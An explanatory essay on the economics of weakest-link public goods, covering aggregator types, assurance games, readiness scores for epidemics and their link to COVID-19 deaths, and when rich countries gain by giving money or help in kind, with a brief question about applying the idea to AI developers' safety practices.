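# Paying to strengthen the weakest contributors to global public goods, and whether it would work for AI safety

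## Why the smallest contribution can set the level of a public good

A public good is a benefit that its supplier cannot withhold from anyone and that one person can use without leaving less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* lists fire protection as a local example, national defence as a national one and measures against climate change as a global one. A global public good benefits people in all or most countries. Markets supply public goods badly because people have little reason to pay for a benefit they will get anyway. They may leave the cost to others, which economists call free riding. If enough people do this, there is less of the good than they would all have been willing to pay for.

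Economists at first assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that many do not. He imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke against the sea. As Brooks retells the story in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, everyone is only as safe as the lowest dyke, because the whole island floods once the sea tops it. If one islander builds a two-metre dyke and a neighbour builds a one-metre dyke, the extra metre adds no protection.

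An islander who builds nothing can't free-ride on the others' dykes, because the water comes in through the gap and floods everyone. An islander who wants more protection than the neighbours can afford gains nothing by building higher at home, and the spare earth would do more good on a neighbour's lower dyke. Most of the later theory grows out of these two points.

### How contributions combine

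In economics, a public good's aggregator is the rule that turns individual contributions into the good's total level. Here g₁, g₂, …, gₙ are the contributions of n parties, and G is the level they all enjoy. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three basic aggregators with the defence of a city, and each aggregator also applies to some global public goods.

| Type of good | Formula | The city's defence | A global example |
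|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ | One wall, as strong as the builders' combined work | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
| Weakest-link | G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ) | One wall of uneven height, as good as its lowest point | Watching for outbreaks of disease |
| Best-shot | G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ) | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | Discovering a vaccine |

Suppose three countries contribute 1, 4 and 5 units. The level of the good is 10 if it is a summation good, 1 if it is a weakest-link good and 5 if it is a best-shot good. Helping one country supply one more unit raises the level of a summation good by the same amount whichever country gets the help. For a best-shot good, the help should go to the country already supplying 5, and for a weakest-link good, to the country supplying 1. In either case, an extra unit from one of the other two countries changes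 nothing.

Real cases are rarely so strict. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original article, gave a formula that covers the ground between the sum and the minimum. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, multiply each by a weight, and add:

G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

If every weight is 1, the level of the good is the sum of the contributions. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, the level is the minimum. If the weights shrink as the contributions grow, the good is what economists now call a weaker-link good, in which the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones still add something. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the three countries above would have a level of 3.5. An extra unit from the lowest contributor would raise that by 1, compared with 0.1 for an extra unit from the highest.

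Arce and Sandler (2001) argue in *Transnational public goods* that this softer case is the more common one among the problems that countries face together. Their examples include pest eradication and protection against computer viruses on a shared network. They note that even on Hirshleifer's island, uneven ground could make a higher dyke somewhat useful to its builder. In one of their numerical examples, two units are worth 4 to each party if each party supplies one, but only 3 if a single party supplies both.

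The literature also describes a few other aggregators. A better-shot good is the reverse of a weaker-link good, in that the largest contribution counts most but smaller ones still help. For example, a less effective vaccine can still be useful if it is easier to store. In a weighted-sum good, each party's contribution has its own fixed weight, which might be higher for countries close to the source of an epidemic. A threshold good provides no benefit until the combined effort passes a certain level.

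### Matching, and why it needs assurance

What a sensible country does depends heavily on the aggregator. *COVID-19 Activities*, by the economist Todd Sandler (2023), shows this with a small game in which countries A and B each decide whether to supply one unit of a weakest-link good, such as a quarantine. A unit costs its supplier 5. If both countries supply one, each gets a benefit worth 7. If only one does, the minimum is still zero and neither country benefits. In each cell below, the first number is A's benefit minus its cost, and the second is B's.

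| Weakest-link good | B contributes nothing | B contributes one unit |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes nothing** | 0, 0 | 0, −5 |
| **A contributes one unit** | −5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the bottom right-hand cell, both countries contribute and each nets 7 − 5 = 2. If either stops contributing, it saves 5 but loses 7, so neither has a reason to stop. The outcome is therefore stable. Game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its choice alone. The top left-hand cell, where neither contributes, is also stable, because a country that starts contributing alone loses 5 and gains nothing.

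Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will contribute if it is confident enough that the other will too. If A believes that B will contribute with probability q, then contributing earns A an average of 7q − 5, and staying out earns 0. A therefore does better on average by contributing when q exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. In general, this threshold is the cost of a unit divided by the benefit of a matched unit. A more dangerous disease raises the benefit, so cooperation requires less trust. If a matched unit were worth 10, the threshold would fall to 50%.

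With a summation good, each unit adds 3.5 to each country's benefit, whoever supplies it. The cost is still 5 and two units are still worth 7 to each country, so only the aggregator has changed.

| Summation good | B contributes nothing | B contributes one unit |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes nothing** | 0, 0 | 3.5, −1.5 |
| **A contributes one unit** | −1.5, 3.5 | 2, 2 |

Here A does better by contributing nothing, whatever B does. If B contributes, A gets 3.5 by not contributing and 2 by contributing. If B does not contribute, A gets 0 by not contributing and −1.5 by contributing. B reasons the same way, so neither contributes and both get 0, when each could have had 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of why public goods are undersupplied. More trust would not solve the problem, because a country that was certain the other would contribute would still want to keep its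 money.

Weakest-link goods are therefore the easier kind to supply when countries are alike. If all countries have the same income and preferences, each wants the same amount, which is also the best amount for the group, so they only need to coordinate. Varian finds that this holds for any number of identical parties.

Sandler extends the game to let each country supply up to three units. It then has four stable outcomes, in which all countries supply the same amount, from zero to three units. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if all supply three units and 2 if all supply one, but nothing in the game itself moves them from the lower level to the higher. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove more generally that any level that all parties match is stable, from zero up to the level preferred by the party that wants the least. Hirshleifer expected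 people to settle on the best of these levels, but Cornes and Hartley say that experiments have not supported this kind of optimism.

The order of moves may matter a lot. In Varian's model, when one party moves first and the other can see its move, only the best stable outcome remains, because the first mover knows that the second will match it. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* had subjects move in sequence, and did find the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. A country that visibly contributes first can therefore achieve some of what a treaty would.

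Weaker-link goods make free riding possible again, because a contribution has some value even when only one country makes it. This matters if they really are the more common kind. Arce and Sandler give an example in which extra units lose their value quickly, so matching is not stable at any level. One country supplies one unit and the other supplies none, though both would be better off if each supplied two.

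### When a country cannot match

All of this assumes that every country can afford to match. In the earlier game with up to three units, if A can pay for three but B can pay for only one, the minimum cannot rise above one, so A's best reply is to supply one unit as well. A then nets 2, instead of the 6 it would have netted with an equally rich partner. If B can afford nothing, A gets nothing either, however rich it is and however much it wants the good. Coordination does not help, because B is held back by a lack of money rather than a lack of trust.

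A country can have this effect without being destitute. In Varian's model the parties value the good equally but differ in what effort costs them, and the party with the highest cost sets the level for everyone. The best level for the group depends on the average cost. Suppose a unit of effort costs 1 for each of four countries and 6 for a fifth. The average is 2, so the group would do best at the level that suits a cost of 2, but if each country decides for itself, they get the level that suits a cost of 6. Adding more countries tends to make things worse, since a larger group is more likely to include one with very high costs, and the world has nearly two hundred states.

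Sandler concludes that richer parties have to raise the contribution of those that cannot afford their share, and calls this shoring up. The donor can give money or supply the good itself on the recipient's territory (an in-kind transfer), for instance by sending staff and equipment. *Global Public Goods* (2023), Sandler's slides for the United Nations, call capacity building "essential when countries differ". Capacity building is help that leaves the recipient able to do the work itself, such as training, laboratories and institutions. The donor might be a single dominant country, a partnership or an international body, though Sandler warns that each potential donor will be tempted to let the others provide the help.

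The case for moving resources to the poor applies only to weakest-link goods. With a summation good, shifting income between two countries that both contribute leaves the total unchanged, because the country that gains income gives more and the one that loses it gives correspondingly less. With a best-shot good, inequality helps, since it takes a rich country to make the largest effort. With a weakest-link good, according to the slides, a more equal distribution of income raises the supply. A donor that pays to raise the minimum benefits from the increase, so it has a reason to pay even if it isn't generous.

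Sandler's examples of weakest-link goods include quarantines, vaccination, the upkeep of global networks, and disease surveillance (noticing and reporting outbreaks). A new infection that spreads unnoticed in a country without working laboratories can reach other countries by plane before anyone raises the alarm, and excellent laboratories elsewhere cannot make up for the weeks lost. After the West African Ebola epidemic, the US National Academies' *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016) similarly found that the lack of working surveillance and response systems in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone was a major reason the outbreaks there were so long and severe, and that regional and global capabilities cannot compensate for such gaps.

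This is good evidence that weak national systems are harmful, but weaker evidence that the weakest one alone sets the level of surveillance for everyone. A good laboratory in a neighbouring country can still catch the first case to cross the border, whereas if surveillance were a pure weakest-link good, one country with none would make everyone else's worthless. The weaker-link description seems closer to the truth. Different activities against a disease can also have different aggregators. Sandler's slides classify surveillance as weakest link but controlling the spread of an outbreak such as Ebola as weighted sum, and *COVID-19 Activities* treats testing people for infection as a summation good. Applying the argument therefore requires classifying the particular activity, rather than "health" or "safety" in general.

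Brooks raises the more basic objection that islanders on Anarchia can build walls around their own land, including the side that faces a neighbour. Brooks imagines a square island split between two people. Each has a coast as long as two sides of the square, and a wall across the middle adds the length of a third side. An islander willing to pay for that extra wall stays dry even if the neighbour builds nothing, so the lowest dyke no longer sets the level for both. Cooperation can still be cheaper, because walling just the coast takes four side lengths and separate defences take five, but the gain from it is now only that saving.

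Sandler's argument still holds despite this objection, but only where the better-off cannot protect themselves without too great a burden. For a contagious disease, the inner wall would be a sealed border, and Sandler argues that infected people who slip past a quarantine can carry the virus far and fast because the world is so connected. Other dangers may be easier to keep out.

Even if the lowest dyke needs raising, somebody has to find out which one it is and settle who should pay whom, for what work and on what terms. The argument for helping the weakest contributor has obvious appeal in artificial intelligence, because developers and states differ widely in how careful they are and one party's carelessness might harm everyone. By that argument, the most careful should pay to improve the safety of the least careful, some of whom are their competitors. Whether it applies to AI safety depends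 on how far the least careful developer determines the risk to everyone else, and on whether that developer lacks resources or has other priorities.

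## Finding the weak links and why they are weak

Before paying to raise the lowest contribution to a public good, a donor should check that this contribution is what limits the total. One way is to compare how much the total would rise if only the lowest contributor improved by one unit with how much it would rise if only a better contributor did. The more the first figure exceeds the second, the stronger the case for helping the lowest contributor. If the two are about equal, the contributions add up, and the donor should pay for extra units wherever they are cheapest.

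The same test shows when help to one country stops being useful. Suppose four countries supply 1, 2, 5 and 5 units of a weakest-link good. Raising the lowest contribution from 1 to 2 raises the level everyone gets to 2, but a third unit there is wasted unless the second-lowest country also improves. To raise everyone's level to 5, the donor has to pay for four extra units in one country and three in the other. If many countries contribute only slightly more than the lowest, helping only the lowest achieves little.

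Nobody can run this experiment on the world's disease surveillance, so people score each country and assume that the lowest-scoring countries matter most. Even if the scores are accurate, they don't show why a country's contribution is low.

### Three reasons for a low contribution

Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, use a simple model to explain why a country contributes only up to a certain level. They write its payoff from a weakest-link good as B(Q) − C(q), where q is the country's own contribution, Q is the smallest contribution anyone makes, B is the benefit and C is the cost. The country will match the others up to that level. Beyond it, one more unit would cost the country more than the benefit it gained, even if all the others matched it.

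A country may therefore contribute little because it has few resources, which makes each unit it contributes a heavy burden. It may have the resources but benefit too little from the public good. Or it may want a high level of the good but doubt that other countries will contribute their share.

In the table below, each unit of the good is worth b to the country, and supplying q units costs it cq²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The country wants b/c units. Each row is a separate case in which the other countries are ready to supply 6 units.

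| Why the contribution is low | b | c | Units it wants | Units it supplies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks means | 12 | 6 | 2 | 2 | Capacity building |
| It gains too little | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Compensation |
| It doubts the others | 12 | 2 | 6 | 2 | Assurance |

All three countries look the same from outside. For the country that lacks means, training and equipment that cut c from 6 to 3 would raise the amount it wants from 2 to 4. The country that gains too little already has the means, but going from 2 units to 4 would leave it worse off by 4, so someone has to offer it at least that much, in money or some other favour. The doubting country needs a good reason to believe that the others will match it, but no aid.

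The wrong remedy is likely to be wasted. New laboratories may stand idle in a country that sees little benefit in using them, and a promise from the neighbours won't help a country without trained staff. Countries can also have more than one of these problems. According to *Advancing Collective Action and Accountability Amid Global Crisis*, which accompanies the GHS Index's worldwide ranking of epidemic readiness, 155 of 195 countries had set aside no national funds in the previous three years to improve their capacity against epidemics. Some of them were rich, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. An AI developer with poor safety practice could likewise be short of staff, indifferent or afraid that its rivals will cut corners.

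### Doubt among equals

Laboratory experiments suggest that doubt is hard to overcome, even though it sounds like the easiest of these problems to solve because everyone already wants the better outcome. In a well-known design by Van Huyck and colleagues, which Caparrós and Finus describe, each member of a group picks an effort level from 1 to 7. A player's payoff is 60, plus 20 times the smallest number anyone in the group picked, minus 10 times the player's own number.

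| Player's own number | Smallest number is 7 | Smallest number is 4 | Smallest number is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 130 | 70 | 10 |
| 4 | – | 100 | 40 |
| 1 | – | – | 70 |

The players are identical, and each can pick 7 and earns the most, 130, if everyone does. Yet when Caparrós, Finus and two colleagues ran the game repeatedly, the smallest number in a group soon fell close to 1 and the average fell below 2. They report that this agrees with Van Huyck's results and many others. The players ended up with about 70 each, a little over half of the possible 130.

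A player who picks 1 is sure to earn 70. Picking 2 earns 80 if nobody else picks 1 and 60 if anybody does, so it is the better bet only if the chance that nobody else picks 1 is above half. With seven other players choosing independently, each would have to be about 91% likely to avoid 1. With 195 others, roughly the number of states in the world, each would have to be 99.6% likely to avoid it. Coordination can fail even if nobody is selfish, because players need only suspect that someone will make a mistake.

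Assurance did help in another version, where players could form a team if everyone who had signed up confirmed it. Each member then proposed a number, and the lowest proposal applied to the whole team, so no member could undercut the rest. Players confirmed their teams about 90% of the time, and the smallest numbers were typically between 4 and 7. This is decent evidence that a binding agreement can raise the minimum without any aid. But the players were identical, and Caparrós and Finus list unequal players and payments between them as topics for future work, so the experiments don't show how well an agreement works when some members also lack means.

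### Scoring countries' readiness for outbreaks

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement among 196 states on preventing the international spread of disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) explains in *IHR States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Reporting* that every state must build and maintain a minimum set of core capacities and report on them each year. These capacities include laboratory testing, early warning, trained staff, emergency response, and checks at ports and airports.

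In the annual report, a country's own officials score it on 35 indicators, each from level 1 to level 5. As *A closer look at the international health regulations capacities in Lebanon* explains, level 1 means very little works. At level 2, the country copes case by case with outside support. At level 3, its systems work nationally but poorly in the regions, and at level 4 they also work in the regions. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005) SPAR second edition* converts the levels into percentages, so a country with level 3 on one indicator and level 4 on another averages 70% across the two.

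Governments have a reason to score themselves too highly, so after the West African Ebola epidemic, WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation in 2016. A team of outside experts reviews the country together with its own specialists, again on a scale from 1 to 5, and publishes the result. The current edition covers 19 areas, from laboratories to food safety. The evaluation is voluntary, and WHO recommends one every four to five years. Coverage is uneven. *Key features of sustainable capacities for risk communication in health emergencies* counted 103 published reports by October 2022, including 44 from Africa and only 2 from the Americas.

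WHO staff compared the two kinds of score in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026), using 108 pairs of assessments from 93 states, with each pair completed in the same year. On average, countries scored themselves 13 points higher out of 100 than external evaluators did. The gap shrank from 20 points in 2016–17 to 6 in 2022–23, as WHO made the two sets of questions more alike.

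The scores agreed best for countries scoring below 40 and above 80. This helps find weak links, since a country that rates itself very low is probably right. But Bishowkarma and colleagues point out that scores near the ends of a scale have less room to differ. Two assessments can also agree and both be wrong.

*Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* reports an average score of 2.70 out of 5 in external evaluations of 96 countries between 2016 and 2019. Detection had the highest average, at 3.23. Averages are the wrong measure for a weakest-link good, so this score is less reassuring for surveillance than it may look. *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities in WHO’s Western Pacific* shows that the region's average self-score rose from 68% in 2021 to 72% in 2022 and then fell to 66% in 2023, but the number of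 countries reporting also changed, from 22 to 19 to 26. Scores in 2023 ranged from 38% in Nauru to 99% in Japan. Kiribati's score fell from 64% to 40% in two years, which could reflect a stricter self-assessment as much as a real decline.

### Whether the scores predicted COVID-19 deaths

COVID-19 was a hard test of these scores and of the Global Health Security (GHS) Index. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit and published it in October 2019. It rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on prevention, detection, response, health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which covers conditions such as government effectiveness.

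Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, found that countries with higher preparedness scores had more Covid-19 deaths per million people by July 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the external evaluations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither score significantly predicted deaths once the model included the share of people aged 65 and over. The scores also explained little of how early a country found its first case, which depended mostly on how many infected travellers it was likely to receive from China.

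*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) studied 177 countries up to September 2021. It used estimates that correct for uncounted infections and deaths, and adjusted for age, income and other background conditions. Neither the GHS Index nor the external evaluations had a meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Age structure alone explained 47% of the differences between countries in that share. Trust predicted infections better than the preparedness scores did. If the link is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections by 40%. That is a big assumption, because high-trust countries also differ in many other ways.

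Timing explained some of the early pattern. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that across major European Union countries and the United Kingdom, the correlation between the index and deaths per head was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

Another problem is that countries with good laboratories and records count more of their dead. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimate that the high-income region recorded 75% of its COVID-19 deaths, compared with 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. After they corrected for this and for age, a 10% higher GHS score was associated with 15.7% fewer deaths in the first 100 days of a country's epidemic. At 300 days the reduction was 10.3%, though the range of uncertainty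 extended to zero.

Rich countries also have older populations, and older people were far more likely to die of COVID-19. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) compared GHS Index scores with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, in 183 countries. Adjusting for age changed the correlation from +0.11 to −0.39, so better-prepared countries now appeared to have fewer excess deaths.

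These findings call for caution because some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index, and both studies rely on estimates from one research group, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When the 2023 study used excess-death estimates from WHO or *The Economist* instead, the relationship disappeared. The study attributes this to those estimates depending more on reported deaths, which would reintroduce the undercounting problem. But where records are poor, the institute also has to estimate deaths, partly from a country's other characteristics, and some of these may be correlated with preparedness. Bollyky and colleagues also used the institute's estimates and found no association, so correcting for undercounting doesn't settle whether the relationship exists.

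Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across the whole sample, higher GHS scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. Smaller groups make a real effect harder to detect, and the sample leans towards richer countries. Still, high scores probably did go with fewer deaths, largely because richer and better-governed countries score higher. Early detection and risk environment were the only categories with a significant link of their own in 2021.

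The scores may be a better guide to more ordinary diseases, since countries with higher external evaluation scores had lower mortality from other infectious diseases. Bollyky and colleagues also say the designers meant the scores to show countries their gaps, not to forecast the outcome of a pandemic.

### Capacity and performance

The United States had the highest GHS score in the world but used its capacity badly, coming 41st of 57 high-income countries on age-adjusted excess deaths in the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues. They blame control measures that differed from state to state, early rules that delayed testing equipment, and mixed messages to the public.

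In *Assessing the role of qualitative factors in pandemic responses*, Tan, Neill and colleagues argue that preparedness scores neglect leadership, willingness to use scientific advice, public trust, social cohesion and cooperation across borders. Their evidence is mostly expert opinion from the middle of the pandemic, when it was easy to credit whichever governments were doing well at the time. But statistics give their argument some support. Government effectiveness had the strongest correlation with death rates (−0.60) of all the items Ledesma and colleagues compared. Risk environment was also the only category of the index linked with lower mortality under all three sets of death estimates.

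The start of the pandemic casts even more doubt on using scores to find weak links. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Challenges Revealed by COVID-19* notes that many of the first countries affected were supposedly among the most capable, and doubts that missing core capacities were the main reason the outbreak in Wuhan became a pandemic. China delayed releasing data it already had on transmission between people, yet in 2021 it scored its own core capacities at 94%.

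More laboratories would not have solved that problem. A government that reports an outbreak early risks blame and closed borders, while much of the benefit goes to other countries. The problem seems to be more that the government gains too little from reporting than that it lacks the means, so the remedy would be to reduce what a country loses by reporting early.

The COVID-19 studies also don't show whether weak countries endanger others. They test whether countries with higher scores fared better themselves, but the case for shoring up weak countries depends on how much doing so protects everyone else. If surveillance were a pure weakest-link good, every country would get the same protection from it regardless of its own score, so comparing countries could not detect the benefit. A better test would trace individual outbreaks and count how many spread abroad because the first country was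 slow to notice or report them.

A capacity score records what a country has, such as laboratories, plans and trained staff, but not whether they work together under pressure. WHO's monitoring framework also includes simulation exercises and reviews after real emergencies. Data on response times would help too. At the World Health Assembly in May 2026, Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked WHO for more information on which core capacities had improved that year, on verification requests that had gone unanswered for more than 24 hours, and on the reasons for those delays. Knowing the reasons would help to distinguish countries that are unable to answer from those that are unwilling.

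## When a richer party gains by paying, and whether to give money or help in kind

When a country contributes little because it is poor, a richer country can pay to raise its contribution. Whether the richer country gains depends partly on the aggregator, which is the way individual contributions combine to determine the level of the good. For a summation good, where that level is the sum of all contributions, the payment may change nothing.

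### Why transfers between contributors can cancel out

Suppose two countries have wealth of 6 and 4, and each divides its wealth between a summation good and private spending. Each wants the level of the good to equal two thirds of the sum of its own wealth and the other's contribution. The richer country then contributes 3.5 and the poorer one 1.5, so the level is 5 and each country has 2.5 left for private spending.

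Now suppose the richer country gives 1 to the poorer one, so that both have 5. Each contributes 2.5, the level is still 5, and each still has 2.5 left. The donor has cancelled out the gift by cutting its own contribution. Economists call this the neutrality theorem, and *Regional Public Goods* (Arce M. and Sandler, 2002) credits Peter Warr with first stating it formally in 1983. It holds because a country treats each unit of the good that others supply like extra income. An international body that taxed both countries and supplied the good itself would have the same problem, because each country would cut its voluntary contribution by the amount it paid in tax.

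*International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid* (Jayaraman and Kanbur, 1999) shows that the result still holds when the donor moves first and anticipates the recipient's response. Giving money and contributing more itself lead to the same outcome, so the donor has no reason to prefer giving money. This was awkward for supporters of aid, some of whom hoped that global public goods would give rich countries a selfish reason to keep paying after the Cold War had ended and public enthusiasm for aid had faded.

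The theorem holds only if both countries contribute before and after the transfer and face the same costs. Money from a foundation that was not already contributing adds to the total. Arce M. and Sandler cite a World Bank estimate that foundations and private philanthropy paid for at least $1 billion of cross-border public goods in 2000. If costs differ, Jayaraman and Kanbur find that the donor should pay for the work wherever it is cheaper. If the United States can cut greenhouse gas emissions more cheaply than Bangladesh, it should cut its own. But it can help preserve wildlife in the Amazon only by giving Brazil the resources to do so.

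With a best-shot good, a country that already makes the largest effort loses by giving money to one that makes a smaller effort. But it may gain by paying the other country to take over. In an example from Cornes and Hartley, two parties each have wealth of 8. The first contributes 4 and gets a payoff of 16, while the second contributes nothing and gets 32. If the first gives 4 to the second instead of contributing, the second contributes 6. The first party's payoff then rises to 24 and the second's to 36.

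Neutrality fails for weakest-link goods because the donor's contributions cannot replace the recipient's. In Jayaraman and Kanbur's example of immunisation, the worldwide level of infection ultimately depends on immunisation in the recipient country, however good the donor's programme is. Moving money to the country that contributes least therefore raises the level of the good for both countries, as long as the recipient spends some of the money on it.

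### What a higher minimum costs the donor

Suppose the recipient spends a fraction f of any extra money on a weakest-link good, and a unit costs $1 everywhere. A gift of $1 then raises the recipient's contribution by f units. The donor must also contribute f more units at home, or the level of the good will not rise. Raising the level by one unit therefore costs the donor 1/f + 1 dollars. That is $2.50 if the recipient spends two thirds of extra money on the good, and $11 if it spends a tenth. By Jayaraman and Kanbur's condition, a selfish donor gives if an extra unit is worth more than 1/f + 1 dollars to it.

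Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, quote the economist Simon Vicary, who wrote in 1990 that such transfers can "involve no altruism on the part of donors". Their own model, which follows a setup by Vicary and Sandler, gives an exact rule for when this happens. Two countries have the same preferences but different wealth. Each country's utility, a number for how well off it is, is

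u = A × c^(1−a) × G^a

Here c is the country's private spending, G is the smaller of the two contributions, and A only sets the scale. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how much the country cares about the public good. With this formula, a country that knows the other will match its contribution spends a fraction a of its wealth on the good.

Call the two countries' total wealth W, and the poor country's wealth after any gift y. The rich country can work out the consequences of a gift as follows:

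1. The poor country will contribute ay.
2. The rich country will match that and no more, so G = ay.
3. After the gift, the rich country holds W − y. Matching costs it ay, which leaves c = W − (1 + a)y for private spending.
4. Its utility is therefore A × (W − (1 + a)y)^(1−a) × (ay)^a, and it wants the y that makes this as large as possible.

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

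a/y = (1 − a)(1 + a) / (W − (1 + a)y)

which simplifies to y = aW/(1 + a). The rich country therefore gives money only if the poor one holds less than a/(1 + a) of their total wealth, and then it tops the poor country up to exactly that share.

With a = 2/3, the threshold is 40%. In the table below, A is 10 and the countries start with 8.25 and 1.75, so the poor one holds 17.5% of the total. The rich country gives it 2.25.

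| | Without aid | After a gift of 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Rich country's wealth | 8.25 | 6 |
| Poor country's wealth | 1.75 | 4 |
| Level of the public good | 1.17 | 2.67 |
| Rich country's private spending | 7.08 | 3.33 |
| Poor country's private spending | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| Rich country's utility | 21.3 | 28.7 |
| Poor country's utility | 9.3 | 21.2 |

The rich country, which has no concern for the poor country, cuts its private spending by more than half and is still better off, because the level of the public good more than doubles.

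The donor gains much less when the two countries are closer in wealth. If they start with 6.25 and 3.75, the rich country gives only 0.25, and its utility rises from 28.6 to 28.7. A small cost of arranging the transfer would cancel that gain. The final outcome is the same in both cases because the donor always tops the recipient up to 4. A poor country that expects aid therefore has little reason to build up its own resources.

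### When paying does not benefit the donor

A donor also has to compare helping with protecting itself. On the island that Brooks describes, a rich islander who adds the inner wall pays 1.5 times as much per unit of height as one who walls only the coast. With wealth of 8.25 and the same utility formula, the rich islander would get a utility of 33.3 from building alone and 28.7 from helping. If the rich islander built alone, the poor one would get 9.3. With these numbers, helping is the better choice for the rich islander only if building alone costs more than about 1.9 times as much as walling only the coast.

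The model also assumes that both countries value the public good equally. Arce M. and Sandler point out that malaria eradication depends on support from countries where the disease poses no real risk. Those countries may have good moral reasons to pay, but they have little selfish reason to. The selfish argument applies better to AIDS, where a donor also protects its own population. If instead the recipient is the one that values the good less, it will spend less of any gift on it, and each extra unit will cost the donor more.

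The formula also assumes that, after the gift, both countries settle on the highest level they are both willing to match. Experiments have gone against this assumption, and Cornes and Hartley give a theoretical reason to doubt it. If a weaker-link good is very close to being weakest-link, an extra unit from one of n identical countries raises the level by only 1/n as much as an extra unit from every country would, so each country stops contributing sooner. With a = 2/3 and wealth of 5 each, two countries would settle at 2.5 instead of 3.33, and larger groups lower still. Aid would have less effect than the formula suggests, because neither country would spend as much as two thirds of its wealth on the good.

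### Supplying the good instead of the money

The example's high value of a makes giving money look more useful than it usually is. No country puts two thirds of its wealth into disease surveillance. If a were 1%, the recipient would spend 99 cents of each dollar on other things, and each extra unit would cost the donor $101. A selfish donor would then give money only if the recipient had less than about 1% of the two parties' combined wealth.

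The donor can avoid this by supplying the good itself in the recipient's territory, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did in 2003 when it sent medical teams to Asia to help control SARS. Suppose a is 1% and the countries have wealth of 90 and 10. Without aid, each country contributes 0.1. A cash gift of 1 would raise the level only to 0.11 and leave the donor worse off. But if the donor supplies 0.45 at home and 0.45 in the recipient's country, the level rises to 0.45 and the donor gains, because each unit of the level now costs it 2 instead of 101.

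The recipient in this example stops contributing its own 0.1, because the donor already supplies more than the recipient would have chosen. Caparrós and Finus (2016) observe in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* that help in kind basically turns a weakest-link good into a summation good. Within the recipient's borders, the donor's units and the recipient's add up, so each can replace the other.

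For the same reason, help in kind can have exactly the same effect as money. In the earlier example of countries with 8.25 and 1.75, where a is two thirds, the recipient would contribute 1.17 without aid. If the donor supplies 2.25 units of the public good instead of giving 2.25 in money, the recipient adds only 0.42. The total is then 2.67 and the recipient has 1.33 left for private spending, the same figures as after the gift of money. A donor that sends vaccines or laboratory equipment to keep aid from being diverted may only be freeing up the recipient's own budget for something else.

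Giving money and helping in kind have different results when the recipient is so poor that the donor does best to supply the recipient's whole share. In Lei and colleagues' model, this happens when the poor country holds less than 1 − [2a/(1 + a)]^a of total wealth, or about 14% when a = 2/3. The table shows the results when the countries start with wealth of 9 and 1.

| | Money | Help in kind |
|---|---|---|
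| What the donor provides in the recipient's country | 3 in money | 3 units of the good |
| Recipient's own contribution | 2.67 | 0 |
| Level of the public good | 2.67 | 3 |
| Donor's utility | 28.7 | 30.0 |
| Recipient's utility | 21.2 | 20.8 |

The donor prefers to help in kind, and the level of the good is higher than with money. The recipient would rather have the money, because it could spend a third of that money on other things. If a is below about 0.26, a donor helping in kind always does best by supplying either the recipient's whole share or none of it. Money and help in kind are therefore seldom equivalent for public goods that take up a small part of national wealth.

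All of these examples assume that a unit of the good costs the same whoever produces it. Vicary and Sandler (2002) studied a game in which countries first choose gifts of money and then contribute to the good at home or abroad. According to Lei and colleagues, this study shows that giving money may leave both countries better off even when they are equally efficient. Caparrós and Finus add that in models of this kind, giving money works even better if the recipient can produce the good more cheaply than the donor. For example, a local nurse may cost much less than one flown in from abroad.

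Suppose the recipient spends a fraction f of any extra money on the good and the rest on other things. Giving it money then buys more of the good than the donor could buy with the same sum only if the recipient's unit cost is less than f times the donor's. A recipient that spends two thirds of extra money on the good must be more than a third cheaper than the donor, and one that spends 1% must have a unit cost less than a hundredth of the donor's.

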